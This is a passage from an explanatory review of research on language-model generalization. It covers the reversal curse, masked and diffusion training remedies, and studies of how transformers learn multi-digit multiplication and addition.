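The two masking methods are hard to compare on the last two datasets because one used a BERT model with 340 million weights and the other a Gemma 3 model with 4 billion. The first row gives better evidence about next-token training. That model trained from scratch on 19,800 facts in both directions and still could not reverse the remaining 200. This result is hard to reconcile with Wang and Sun's success with unnamed entities. Differences in training length or in how the entities share representations may explain the discrepancy.

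The last column comes from a test in which the researchers never hid A, the item that the reversed question asks for. The model saw A and B together throughout training and could use each to help restore other words, but it scored zero on every dataset. In a related test, the researchers hid everything except B, and the model could not complete "A is" with B, although its training sentences used that exact order. The models in both tests learned to produce only the words they had to restore during training.

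Coda-Forno and colleagues then examined whether a successful model stored each fact once, in a form it could use in both directions, or as two separate entries. They recorded the network's internal state just before it answered a forward question and compared it with the states for the reversed question and for other facts. The forward and reversed states were far apart, and in the BERT-style model the forward state was about as different from the reversed state as from the states for unrelated facts.

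A consistent transformation, a kind of general "reverse this" operation, could still link two distant states. To look for one, the researchers trained a simple classifier to recognize the difference between a fact and its reverse. In the left-to-right model, the classifier could not distinguish that difference from the difference between two unrelated facts. In the BERT-style model, the difference looked like that between two facts about the same subject. The classifier could detect only linear patterns, so a more complicated transformation may exist.

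The evidence therefore favors the view that a model stores a fact as two entries, one for each direction. A telephone company could likewise print a second directory sorted by number, which would let callers look things up either way, but a change of number would have to be corrected in both books. Editing a fact inside a trained model seems to raise a similar problem. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that an edit made for one direction may have no effect when the question comes from the other.

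Even so, the masked models had learned more than that two words go together. After training on "femp are more dangerous than glon", a model never answered "femp" when asked what glon are more dangerous than. The researchers acknowledge that one could call this genuine generalization and treat the number of entries as an implementation detail.

Masked training that hides A in "A is B" puts the blank before B, while the reversed question puts it after B. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) examines why training on one order helps with the other. In a one-layer model, the support that B gives to A is the product α × Y. Y is the stored strength of the link from B to A, which is the same wherever the words appear, and α is the blank's attention to B, which depends on position. Training with the blank before B increases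 Y, which also helps with the reversed question if the blank still attends to B.

If so, transfer should depend on how a model encodes position. Jeon and colleagues trained one-layer models on ten-token sequences in a single order, using three common encodings. With each encoding, the models learned the trained order almost perfectly. Accuracy in the reverse order was 11.5% with an encoding that mixes position into the stored content, 43.1% with one that affects only attention, and 99.8% with one that adds a simple distance penalty to attention. A left-to-right model of similar size scored zero in the reverse order.

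The same group tested two language models, LLaDA (8 billion weights) and Dream (7 billion), that write by masked diffusion, starting from blanks and filling them in over several rounds. After fine-tuning on facts in one direction only, LLaDA correctly answered 44% to 82% of reversed questions about family relations and a general set of facts, and Dream 35% to 54%. Three left-to-right models stayed below 16%, and the newest of them, Qwen 3.5, got between 0% and 3%. Diffusion models thus still have the curse, but in a much weaker form.

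### Sentences that say nothing new

These remedies all train the model to produce A while B is in view. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a remedy that avoids this by adding statements that a thing is itself, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". They call this an identity bridge.

The reason this could work lies in a preference of the training procedure. A real transformer stores associations in a product of two matrices, not in a single table. Many such products fit the same data, and gradient descent, the standard training method, tends toward the one with the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values and a rough measure of its complexity. A simplified table for one couple shows the effect. Let its rows be the name read and its columns the name produced:

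| Training data | Alice row | Bob row, reverse left empty | Norm | Bob row, reverse filled in | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Alice's husband is Bob" | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 2 |
| The same, plus both identities | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | √5 ≈ 2.24 | (1, 1) | 2 |

With only the forward fact, the simplest table leaves the reverse cell empty. With the identities added, filling that cell makes all four entries equal, which is a simpler pattern than leaving it empty. Ma and colleagues prove theorems that also cover competing names and the words for the relations. They show that a one-layer transformer trained only on forward facts gives every possible wife of Bob the same score, while one also trained on the identities gives Alice the highest score. Their proofs assume that attention is fixed and that "husband" and "wife" have exactly opposite representations.

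In practice, the method worked only partly. The researchers fine-tuned a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion weights on 100 invented couples. With plain identity sentences, the model never learned to reverse the facts, and about 60% of the time it answered that Bob's wife was Bob. When the researchers rewrote Alice's sentence as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and repeated each original fact six times, the model answered about half of the reversed questions correctly, compared with none after training on the forward facts alone.

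The rewritten sentence helps somewhat, since it trains the model to answer a question about a wife with "Alice". But no training example put Bob before Alice, so the model must have combined separate statements to get from Bob to Alice. This makes it hard to treat the curse as proof that left-to-right models can only memorize facts as given. The success is fragile, though. Accuracy was nearly 100% when the names were single-token numbers but 10% when they were three tokens long, which fits Wang and Sun's view that multi-token names are part of the problem. Accuracy also ranged from 12% to 55% depending on the strength of weight decay, a training setting that keeps weights small.

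### Learning a fact and reading it

All of these remedies change training, but a model usually needs none of them when the fact is in its context. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on reversed questions about invented celebrities. The model's scores were close to perfect when the whole set of facts was in its context, and close to zero when it was fine-tuned on the set instead.

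The second score is below the 25% expected from guessing, since the test compared the probability of the correct name with those of three others. Whatever description it was given, the fine-tuned model always gave higher probabilities to names it had learned to produce, much like the masked models that could produce only what they had been trained to produce. Lin and colleagues showed the model the options in their multiple-choice test, but Lampinen and colleagues did not, so their model could not use the names as cues.

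Fine-tuning worked better when the facts belonged to a larger body of knowledge. The researchers took a real hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects, replaced its words with nonsense words, and wrote 2,200 short articles about it. After fine-tuning on these, the model reversed some relations at above-chance rates. The researchers suggest that other facts helped it infer the reversed relations indirectly. A model that has learned "birds include eagles" may also have read that eagles have wings, which connects eagles to birds without any reversal. Most of what a language model learns about the real world has this kind of support, unlike facts about invented celebrities.

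What a model infers from documents in its context can also be used to improve its training. The researchers put the training documents in a model's context, had it write out rephrasings, reversals and other consequences of them, and then fine-tuned on the documents and these additions together. Scores on the reversed celebrity questions rose to about the level reached when the model had the documents in context. A developer who did this on a large scale could release a model that showed little sign of the curse, even though each training step still taught one direction.

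Very small models may fail even when the fact is in the prompt. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) gave small models like GPT-2 a sentence about a father and son and asked them to complete the reversed statement. The models were biased toward the wrong name. This bias was weaker in larger models and in a design that carries forward a representation of each whole sentence.

### Do current models still have the curse?

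A correct answer to a reversed question is weak evidence that a model can reverse facts, because its training data may have included the fact in both orders, or it may have found the answer through a web search. Well-known facts appear on the web in both orders, but Golovneva and colleagues note that many others appear rarely or only once, and so in one direction.

The best direct test of recent leading models rules out help from search and context, but not from training data that states a fact in both directions. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) questioned 13 models, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, about 2,150 facts from Wikipedia without giving them tools. A direct question asked for the item that came later in the Wikipedia passage, and a reverse question asked for the earlier one. For example, a reverse question based on a passage about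 the band Oasis asks which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

Reverse questions were harder for these models, but much less so than in the controlled experiments. Without reasoning first, the leading models usually answered both the direct and the reverse questions correctly for 67% to 75% of the facts. On multiple-choice questions, the reverse direction was no harder. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could supply 95% to 98% of the facts when given the original text leading up to them, so the problem was mostly retrieval. This matches what Lin and colleagues found in much smaller models.

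Letting the models reason before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not reliably recall, and helped especially with reverse questions. Calderon and colleagues compare this to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. A model could also be working around the curse by listing bands from Manchester and checking what it remembers about each. That would help it find Oasis, but it wouldn't help it find Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son if he weren't famous.

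The lower scores on reverse questions don't measure the curse itself, because pages outside Wikipedia may well state the same facts in the opposite order, and the two kinds of question can differ in difficulty for reasons unrelated to training. Recall was often more than 25 points worse for obscure facts than for popular ones, although the leading models had stored almost as many obscure facts as popular ones. Either one-way training data or a lack of repetition would produce this pattern.

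The reversal curse still appears in controlled tests. In 2026, after next-token training, Gemma 3 scored near 0% on reversed facts and Qwen 3.5 scored 3% or less, even though Qwen answered 81% to 100% of questions correctly in the trained direction. Both models have only 4 billion weights and learned the facts through fine-tuning. Newer models and better reasoning training have therefore not removed the failure at that size.

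There seems to be no good test of whether the leading models have the reversal curse. Such a test would require training one of them on invented facts in a single, known order, with no automatic rewriting of the data. The model would then have to answer the reversed questions without search, both with and without written reasoning. Size alone is unlikely to have solved the problem, since the largest GPT-3 did no better than the smallest in 2023. But developers may have changed the training data or objective in ways outsiders can't see.

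## Why was failure at multiplication taken as a sign of memorization?

The reversal curse affects single facts, so a model could have it and still handle rules well. Long multiplication tests more directly whether models learn algorithms, because the method taught in school works for numbers of any length. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on multiplication and two other tasks. They concluded that transformers largely solve such tasks by matching parts of each problem to parts of the training data.

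*Faith and Fate* argues that the models string together remembered steps without a general method, rather than looking up whole answers. On this account, a model that gets 7 × 49 right may have seen 7 × 9 = 63 and 7 × 4 = 28 many times and combined them. The paper calls this "linearized subgraph matching". Gallagher (2024), in an explainer with the same title, compares such a model to a search engine that retrieves roughly similar examples and stitches them together.

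### Long multiplication as a graph

To say what counts as a piece of a problem, Dziri and colleagues drew each calculation as a computation graph. The graph contains every value that the algorithm produces, with arrows from the earlier values used to compute it. For 7 × 49 it looks roughly like this:

| Operation | Values | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Read the input digits | 7, 4, 9 | 0 |
| Multiply 7 × 9 and 7 × 4 | 63, 28 | 1 |
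| Split 63 into a digit to write and a carry | 3, 6 | 2 |
| Add the carry to 28 | 34 | 3 |
| Split 34 the same way | 4, 3 | 4 |
| Join the digits | 343 | 5 |

A value's layer is the length of the longest path from an input to that value. The graph's depth is its highest layer, here 5, and represents the number of steps that must happen one after another.

Width is meant to capture how many values someone must keep track of at once. The formal definition takes each value's shortest distance from an input and picks the most common distance. This is awkward for a graph this small, because distances 0, 2 and 3 tie with three values each. The researchers also used a simpler measure, average parallelism, which is the number of values divided by the depth, or 11 / 5 = 2.2 for 7 × 49. All these measures tend to grow with the length of the numbers. Multiplying two three-digit numbers takes nine one-digit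 products, and multiplying two four-digit numbers takes sixteen.

### Near-perfect scores that stopped at the trained sizes

GPT-4 correctly answered 59% of problems that multiplied two three-digit numbers, and ChatGPT answered 55%. On four-digit by four-digit problems, GPT-4 got only 4% right, according to *Faith and fate* (Dziri, 2023), a short summary of the work for a general audience. When the researchers included a few worked examples in the prompt with every step written out, GPT-4's score rose to 92% on three-digit problems but was still near zero on the largest ones.

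The models might have failed because they had seen too little multiplication, so the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million problems with their answers. These covered almost every problem of eight sizes, up to three digits by three and four digits by two. The researchers held back a tenth of the problems for testing, and GPT-3 was nearly perfect on held-back problems of the trained sizes. Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations* (2025) reports that it scored 2% on four-digit by three-digit problems, which have one more digit than the largest training problems. Dziri told the magazine that models which truly reasoned "should get the implicit algorithm".

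The high score on held-back problems matters as much as the 2%, because it rules out a plain lookup table. Adapting the answer to a similar problem would also be hard, since a small change to one number alters several digits of the product. For example, 437 × 218 is 95,266 and 437 × 219 is 95,703. A model that treated 437 × 218 and 218 × 437 as the same problem could have looked up some answers, since the training data included three-digit problems in both orders. But with a random split, about a fifth of the held-back problems would have had no reversed version in training. GPT-3 had learned something that worked for new problems with numbers of familiar lengths, which fits a rule limited to the trained range better than it fits stored answers.

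Training on written steps did not extend that range. The researchers fine-tuned another copy of GPT-3 on full worked solutions to problems of up to three digits by two digits. By Gallagher's reading, it scored 92% to 100% on problems of those sizes and much worse on all larger ones.

Neural networks sometimes start to generalize long after they have fitted their training data, which is called grokking. To look for it, Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-3 on questions and answers for 420,000 steps, which cost $50,000, and on written solutions for 30,000 steps, which cost $40,000. Neither run improved performance on larger problems. But the runs made 60 and 40 passes through the data, and grokking can take far longer. In *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025), a small model needed 36,000 passes to reach 96% accuracy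 on new combinations in one artificial task.

The two other tasks produced the same pattern. In the logic puzzle, a model uses clues to work out who lives in which house and details such as what pet each person owns. GPT-4 solved every puzzle with two houses and two attributes, 10% of those with four of each, and none with five of each. In the other task, a model picks numbers from a list to get the highest total without taking two neighbors, so the best choice from 3, 2, 1, 5, 2 is 3 and 5. Programmers solve this with dynamic programming, which uses the solutions for shorter lists to solve longer ones. After fine-tuning on lists of up to five numbers, GPT-3 did well on lists of those lengths but poorly on lists of six to ten. It often gave answers that were too short, another sign that what it had learned depended on length.

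### Digits that don't require the whole calculation

Even when GPT-4 got a product wrong, it often got the first and last digits right. Dziri and colleagues explained that those digits depend on only a small part of the calculation. In 37 × 48 = 1,776, the final 6 comes from 7 × 8 = 56 alone, because the 3 and the 4 stand for tens and cannot affect the last digit. The 3 and the 4 are enough to determine the first digit, because products with those leading digits range from 30 × 40 = 1,200 to 39 × 49 = 1,911 and so all start with 1.

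The middle digits take more work. The tens digit requires adding the 5 carried from 56, 3 × 8 = 24 and 7 × 4 = 28. The sum is 57, so the tens digit is 7. The hundreds digit depends on all four one-digit products.

The researchers measured this with relative information gain:

RelativeIG(Y, X) = (H(Y) − H(Y | X)) / H(Y)

Here Y is a digit of the answer and X is a set of input digits. H(Y) is the entropy of Y, its average uncertainty in bits, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows X. The result is 0 if X tells us nothing about Y and 1 if X settles it. For example, the last digit of a random product has an entropy of about 3.03 bits. Knowing the last digit of one of the two numbers reduces this to about 2.36 bits on average, so the relative information gain is 0.67 / 3.03, or about 0.22. Knowing both last digits leaves no uncertainty, which gives 1. For two-digit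 by two-digit problems, the values for pairs of input digits include:

| Digit of the four-digit answer | Known input digits | Relative information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Last | Both last digits | 1.00 |
| First | Both first digits | 0.79 |
| Third | Both last digits | 0.11 |
| Second | Both first digits | 0.10 |

The models' partial successes matched these predictions, whether or not the models wrote out their steps. The models were also good at predicting the answer's order of magnitude and the number of zeros at its end. Dziri and colleagues concluded that transformers learn direct links between a few input digits and an output digit, which can be mistaken for multi-step reasoning.

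A correct last digit is weak evidence that a model isn't using the school method, because the last digit of a product always depends only on the last digits of the numbers multiplied, and the school method uses this rule too. A correct first digit followed by wrong middle digits is stronger evidence. The school method works from right to left and reaches the first digit last, after all the carrying, so a model that often gets only the middle digits wrong has probably estimated the size of the answer separately.

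Deng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, found the same pattern in two newer open models, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, after fine-tuning them on problems with three- to five-digit numbers. Accuracy was above 95% for the first and last digits but fell to about 10% for the middle digits, the same as guessing. They argue that models first learn rules that need few input digits, then rules that need more, and never learn the algorithm.

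Deng and colleagues' results may also show an early stage of learning. Middle digits depend on more of the input, so almost any learner would find them harder. The largest training set had 64,800 problems, while there are 8.1 billion five-digit by five-digit problems. By their account, accuracy on the middle digits improves as training continues and the model uses more of the input. However, the results give no reason to think that what the model eventually learns would work for longer numbers.

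### Had the models seen the pieces before?

The most direct test of the matching hypothesis was whether the parts of a calculation had appeared in training. Dziri and colleagues took each value in a model's written working and collected everything that led to it. In 7 × 49, the piece that ends in 34 includes the digits 7, 4 and 9, the products 63 and 28, and the carried 6. The same piece occurs in 7 × 249, because 249 also ends in 49. They counted how often each piece appeared in the training data, averaged the counts at each depth of the calculation, and compared the averages for problems the model got right with those for problems it got wrong.

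The pieces of correctly solved problems had appeared in training significantly more often than those of incorrectly solved ones, both in multiplication and in the list task. At greater depths the counts approached zero for both groups, because none of the test problems had appeared in training. The researchers thought the correlation suggested that pattern matching, rather than general reasoning, may produce the correct answers.

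The researchers' method weakens that inference because they counted pieces of the model's own working, including its mistakes. If a model writes 7 × 4 = 27, that piece will match nothing in a set of correct solutions, and neither will any later piece that contains the 27. Wrong answers will therefore tend to have fewer matches however the model works. A pupil who followed the school method and sometimes slipped would show the same correlation. Problem size could strengthen the correlation, since longer problems have more pieces that are too long to have appeared in training and more chances for error.

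Any learner would also need some matches, since the school method relies on a table of one-digit products. As with Shintani's sums, a fairer test would hold out only combinations of known parts. It would also compare problems of equal difficulty.

Chang and colleagues did something similar with artificial tasks. They object that most such studies use tasks with several regularities a model could exploit, and that researchers decide only afterward which successes to call pattern matching. In multiplication, for example, the order of the numbers doesn't matter and the same step repeats in every column.

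One paper defines pattern matching as substitution. If two fragments of input gave the same result every time they appeared in the same context during training, a learner can treat them as interchangeable. It can then answer a new question if swapping such fragments turns the question into one from the training data. This definition determines in advance which questions pattern matching can answer.

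In one experiment, they trained a small GPT-2 model on combinations of random tables, which contain no other regularity. The model did better on questions within reach of these swaps when more training examples supported each swap. On questions out of reach, it stayed at the 2% expected from guessing, but no learner could have done better, because the missing entries of a random table can't be inferred from the rest. The experiment shows that transformers can match patterns and that they need a lot of evidence to do it well. It didn't test what they do when a general rule is available, as in multiplication.

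### What the mistakes looked like

Dziri and colleagues also sorted each value in the models' written working into one of four categories. The examples below again use 7 × 49.

| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | The value and everything leading to it are right | 28 + 6 = 34 |
| Local error | The inputs are right but the step is wrong | 7 × 4 = 27 |
| Propagation error | The step is right but an input is wrong | 27 + 6 = 33 |
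| Restoration error | The value is right but the computation behind it is wrong | 27 + 6 = 34 |

Almost all values were fully correct in the first layers, but that share dropped toward zero in deeper layers, where propagation errors usually outnumbered local ones. The researchers concluded that the models could perform single steps, perhaps from memory, but failed to plan and combine them.

Propagation errors are weak evidence for that conclusion. A model that writes 27 + 6 = 33 after an earlier mistake has still taken the right two numbers and added them correctly, as someone following the procedure would. The four categories also don't separate bad planning from bad arithmetic. The models sampled from the most likely tokens instead of always choosing the top one, which can introduce errors wherever a model is unsure. Some of the mistakes may have come from this setting. The researchers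 also argued mathematically that small error rates compound over long calculations, but compounding would hurt a model that had learned the right algorithm too.

Restoration errors are harder to reconcile with a working procedure, and they were common in the logic puzzles and the list task. In four-digit by two-digit multiplication, a problem size the model had not trained on, 82.3% of its correct final answers came after at least one mistake in the working. So at least some of the written steps often had no effect on the final answer.

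Dziri and colleagues suggest that the model had seen many of these products during its original training. That may explain some cases, but web pages are unlikely to state the answers to most of the 810,000 problems of this size. The model may also have used another internal method, as Claude did when it estimated a sum but said it had carried the 1. In either case, the finding is good evidence that training on worked solutions does not ensure that a model uses them.

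### A procedure learned in part

The study's broadest claim was that these models face a fundamental obstacle because they write from left to right, and that writing out the steps cannot remove it. All the models tested write this way, so the experiments could not separate this cause from others, such as the training method. Later work counts against the strong form of this claim. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) examines a transformer that learned multi-digit multiplication through a different training method. The University of Chicago's *Why can’t powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* reports that this model reached 100% accuracy, compared with less than 1% after standard fine-tuning.

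The range of sizes was narrow too, partly because of cost. The researchers estimated that fine-tuning GPT-3 on every problem up to five digits by five would have cost about $12 million, even without written steps. Eight sizes give a learner little evidence of how the method extends to larger problems. More variety can help, at least in other systems. In *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025), a tool-using network that is not a transformer generalized more reliably as the longest trained number grew from 5 to 20 digits, and eventually handled 1,000 digits.

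The form of the written steps also affects accuracy. Dziri and colleagues tried several layouts, all of the school method, and kept the best. When Deng and colleagues fine-tuned models on different methods, accuracy was 73% with no steps, 86% with standard multiplication, and 98% with the ancient Egyptian method, which relies on repeated doubling. They did not test whether any of these generalized to longer numbers.

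One objection to the study is that GPT-3 processes numbers in groups of digits, which may make the columns harder to identify. To check this, the researchers trained a smaller model, GPT-2 XL, from scratch on about 90 million problems of up to four digits by four, with each digit as its own token. It still failed on three-digit by three-digit problems. Because these were within its trained range, the failure provides little evidence about generalizing to longer numbers. It also means the model had not memorized the answers to problems of that size.

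*Limits of Transformer Language Models on Learning to Compose Algorithms* (2024) gives more support for the idea that models fail to reuse what they know. It treats multiplying by a single digit and adding as separate tasks, and examines how much they help a model learn full multiplication. The researchers speculate that models do not properly reuse these parts and learn each larger task from scratch.

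A model can also learn much of the multiplication procedure and still get many final answers wrong. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) reports that very small models reliably learned the individual products and the zeros that shift them into place, but failed when they had to add as many as nine terms at once instead of keeping a running total. A low score on whole problems would badly understate what these models could do.

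Dziri and colleagues acknowledged that they could not inspect the internal activity of GPT-3 or GPT-4, so they could only relate what a model wrote to the text before it. Remembered fragments and a half-learned procedure can lead to much the same written steps. To tell them apart, researchers need a model whose internal computation they can examine.

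## What do transformers compute when they do arithmetic?

Researchers can inspect every weight and intermediate value in a small transformer of their own. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, by Xiaoyan Bai, Itamar Pres and colleagues, compares a network that fails at long multiplication with one of the same size that succeeds.

Two networks, each with two layers, were trained from scratch on the same 80,800 problems, about 0.1% of all multiplications of two four-digit numbers. The first, trained only on questions and answers, got about 1% of new problems right, and a 12-layer version did no better. The second was trained by implicit chain of thought, which starts with written steps and gradually removes them. For 12 × 34, the full training text would be "12 × 34 = 48 + 360 (408) = 408", where 48 is 12 × 4, 360 is 12 × 30, and the number in brackets is the total so far. Each pass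 through the data removed eight more tokens from the start of the steps, until only the question and answer remained. After 13 passes, this network answered all 1,000 test problems correctly without writing any steps.

The network that failed hadn't memorized its training problems either. It got about 81% of individual digits right, but only about 1% of the full answers to problems it had trained on, where a lookup table would have scored 100%.

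### Multiplying column by column

To describe what a network has to compute, Bai and colleagues number the digits of each factor from the right, starting at zero, so that a_0 and b_0 are the ones digits. Before any carrying, the total for column k is

s_k = the sum of a_i × b_j over all pairs with i + j = k.

Adding the carry from the previous column gives t_k = s_k + r_(k−1), where the first column has no carry. The digit to write is c_k = t_k mod 10, the remainder after dividing by 10. The next carry is r_k = ⌊t_k / 10⌋, the number of whole tens. For 12 × 34:

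| Column | Products | s_k | Carry in | t_k | Digit written | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones (k = 0) | 2 × 4 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Tens (k = 1) | 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Hundreds (k = 2) | 1 × 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

When both factors have four digits, the thousands column adds four products of digits, and the carry into it depends on six more. A network doesn't need to go back to those six if it keeps track of t_k, the sum of column k's products and the carry into that column, because the carry into the next column can be computed from t_k alone.

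The researchers tested whether each network used the right digits by changing one input digit at a time and measuring how the scores for each output digit changed. In the successful network, changing an input digit affected the scores for the output digits that depend on it. In the other network, the scores for the middle digits of the answer stayed the same when some of the earlier input digits changed. They also used a linear probe, a simple formula fitted to estimate t_k from each network's internal state. Its estimates were much more accurate for the successful network.

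### Storing products for later

Attention lets a transformer's computation at one token use information from earlier tokens. Each layer has several attention heads, which can draw on different tokens. In the successful network's first layer, a head typically draws on two digits at a time, one from each factor, and stores information about their product at the current position. The second layer retrieves this information when needed.

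The hundreds digit, for example, depends on a_2 × b_0, a_1 × b_1 and a_0 × b_2, plus the carry. The network stores information about a_2 × b_0 at the position of b_0, and about the other two products at the position of b_2. It stores information about two of the products that determine the carry at the position of the answer's ones digit. Just before the network writes the hundreds digit, attention heads in the second layer read from these positions.

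An attention head that gives a share α of its attention to one digit and the rest to another outputs αA + (1 − α)B, where A and B are lists of numbers that represent the two digits. For 7 × 9, the stored information is therefore a blend that identifies the pair of digits, not the product 63. Later parts of the network can work out the product from this blend, but like the school method, they still need something like a small table of one-digit products to do it.

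### Why ordinary training stalls

In ordinary training, the network quickly learned the ones, tens and leading digits of the eight-digit answer, then the hundreds digit. It never learned the four digits in between. Training kept adjusting the weights to reduce the errors on those digits, but the errors stopped shrinking. Bai and colleagues conclude that the network was stuck in a local optimum, where small adjustments to the weights don't reduce the errors.

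The arithmetic suggests why small adjustments don't help. A network that has three of the four products in the thousands column is still mostly guessing the digit. The last digit of the missing product is nearly as uncertain as a digit chosen at random, so training provides little reward for getting part of a column right. Written steps avoid this problem by giving the network easier intermediate results to predict.

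To test their diagnosis, the researchers returned to training without written steps and added a second objective, predicting the running sum t_k in each column:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × the average of (predicted t_k − t_k)²

Here λ is the weight of the added objective. Unlike a digit, t_k can be nearly right, and including another product usually brings the prediction closer to the true value. With the added objective, the two-layer network reached 99% accuracy. It learned a similar way of storing and retrieving products, and it also developed a head that attended to all the digits it needed at once.

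This result is good evidence that the network had the capacity to multiply but had lacked a suitable training signal. However, the researchers chose t_k because they already knew the algorithm, so the experiment doesn't show that a network would find the algorithm unaided.

Ordinary training does not always fail. Bai and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Yang and colleagues in which a fine-tuned model with 2 billion weights reached 95% accuracy. They treat this as a further sign of the problem because accuracy leveled off below 100%. But 95% is far above 1%, which makes it hard to argue that transformers trained only on questions and answers cannot learn multiplication.

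### The order of the digits

A much smaller model did better still when researchers changed how they wrote the problems. In *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic*, Shen, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights to multiply without writing out intermediate steps. Their 300,000 training problems covered every combination of factor lengths from one to five digits. They tried adding zeros so that all factors had the same length, and writing the answer backward, with the ones digit first.

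| Layout | Four-digit × four-digit | Five-digit × five-digit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8% | 1% |
| Answer backward | 28% | 2% |
| Added zeros | 73% | 59% |
| Both changes | 100% | 100% |

Writing the answer backward helps because each digit then depends only on columns the model has already worked through. In the usual order, the model has to account for every carry before it can write the first digit. The added zeros help by keeping each column in a fixed place. With both changes, a model trained on numbers of up to 15 digits was almost perfect on those of up to 12 and scored 84% when both numbers had 15 digits.

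Lookup can't explain these scores, because the training data contained fewer than 0.0002% of all five-digit by five-digit problems. But the scores don't show length generalization, since every test problem was within the trained range.

This model's success is puzzling because Bai and colleagues' 12-layer network failed, even though it also wrote its answers backward and its factors were all the same length. One difference is that Shen and colleagues used almost four times as many problems and included short ones. Adding zeros turns a short problem into a long one in which most products are zero. The model could have learned columns with one or two products before full ones, but confirming this would require a direct comparison of the two sets of training problems.

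Qiu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers*, tested how digit order affected a one-layer network that multiplied five-digit numbers by a single digit. With three attention heads, the network was 89.8% accurate when it wrote the answer in the usual order and 99.3% accurate when it wrote the answer backward. In the usual order, one head handled the product at the current digit, another the carry from the digit to its right, and the third a carry from further along. Disabling the first head sharply increased errors in basic multiplication, while disabling the others had little effect on those errors. The three heads covered only three neighboring digits, which is too few when a carry passes through several columns, as in 47,134 × 9.

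Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, found a similar pattern in addition problems. A one-layer network learned the ones digit first, because it needs no carry, and had the most trouble with carries that pass through several columns. A sum such as 55,555 + 44,445 = 100,000 would be especially hard for this network, because the first digit depends on a carry that starts in the ones column.

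Another option is to keep the usual digit order and change the procedure. Lumbantobing and Situngkir (2026), in *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models*, trained a model with 86 million weights on GASING, an Indonesian teaching method that works from left to right. The model solved over 80% of new problems. They tested which written steps it relied on by blocking its access to particular ones. They found that it learned the procedure first and only later began to recall intermediate results without working them out, so recall in this model developed from the procedure.

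### Keeping track of columns in longer numbers

Carrying works for numbers of any length, but a transformer must first determine which digits belong in the same column. It does this using a position encoding, which marks each token's place in the sequence. If the encoding numbers the tokens in order, the label on the second number's ones digit changes with the length of the first number. Problems longer than any in training also contain labels that never appeared in training.

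When Shen and colleagues trained a model to add numbers of up to 10 digits with written steps, it failed on longer numbers. It left out some digits and stopped after 10 steps, as if it had learned the length as part of the rule. Inserting random spaces between digits helped by making fixed positions less useful, and so did repeating more information at each step. At best, these changes extended the range to 12 digits.

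McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024) achieved a much larger extension in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, using what they call Abacus Embeddings. They wrote numbers backward and labeled each digit by its place within its own number, so all the ones digits in a problem shared a label, as did all the tens digits. The training numbers had at most 20 digits, so if the labels had always started at 1, those above 20 would have gone untrained. They therefore started the labels at a random point between 1 and 100 in training.

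A standard transformer with these labels averaged 92.9% accuracy on sums longer than those in its training data, up to 100 digits. Accuracy rose to 99.1% in a version that fed the original input back in at every layer and applied the same layers repeatedly, since repeated layers suit a procedure that repeats one step. The models handled up to 120 digits, six times the trained length, while the previous record was two and a half times. A rule limited to the trained range could not have produced these results.

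The labels give the model part of the solution, because they show which digits to add together. They also limit how long the numbers can be, since the model can't use labels it never saw in training. But the model still had to learn to add the digits and pass on the carries, and it kept doing so correctly over far more columns than it had trained on. McLeish and colleagues note that in earlier work, which marked columns with extra symbols, the results depended partly on the model's random starting weights. Some training runs were almost perfect at 100 digits, while others scored 0% at 90.

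Ordinary encodings still give poor results in controlled studies from 2026. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* used rotary encoding, which is common in current models and represents the distance between tokens. Several of its networks got every test addition right within the trained range of up to three digits, but accuracy fell to 0% on four-digit numbers, even with written steps. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026) reports a best score of 64.5% for improved transformers and related designs on one benchmark's binary addition task.

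Some of the difficulty comes from writing numbers in a line. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that the distant connections Bai and colleagues describe come from this layout. If the digit products are arranged in a two-dimensional grid instead, each step involves only neighboring cells, and a network with 321 weights can do the multiplication. The network's designers built the structure of multiplication into it, so its success doesn't show that a transformer would discover that structure. But the result does make failure at multiplication weaker evidence about a model's general ability to learn rules.

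### A bag of heuristics

Networks trained only on arithmetic show what transformers can learn, but models trained on ordinary text may do arithmetic differently. Nikankin and colleagues examined four such models: Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They used short problems in which each number was a single token, with numbers up to 1,000 for the smaller Llama model.

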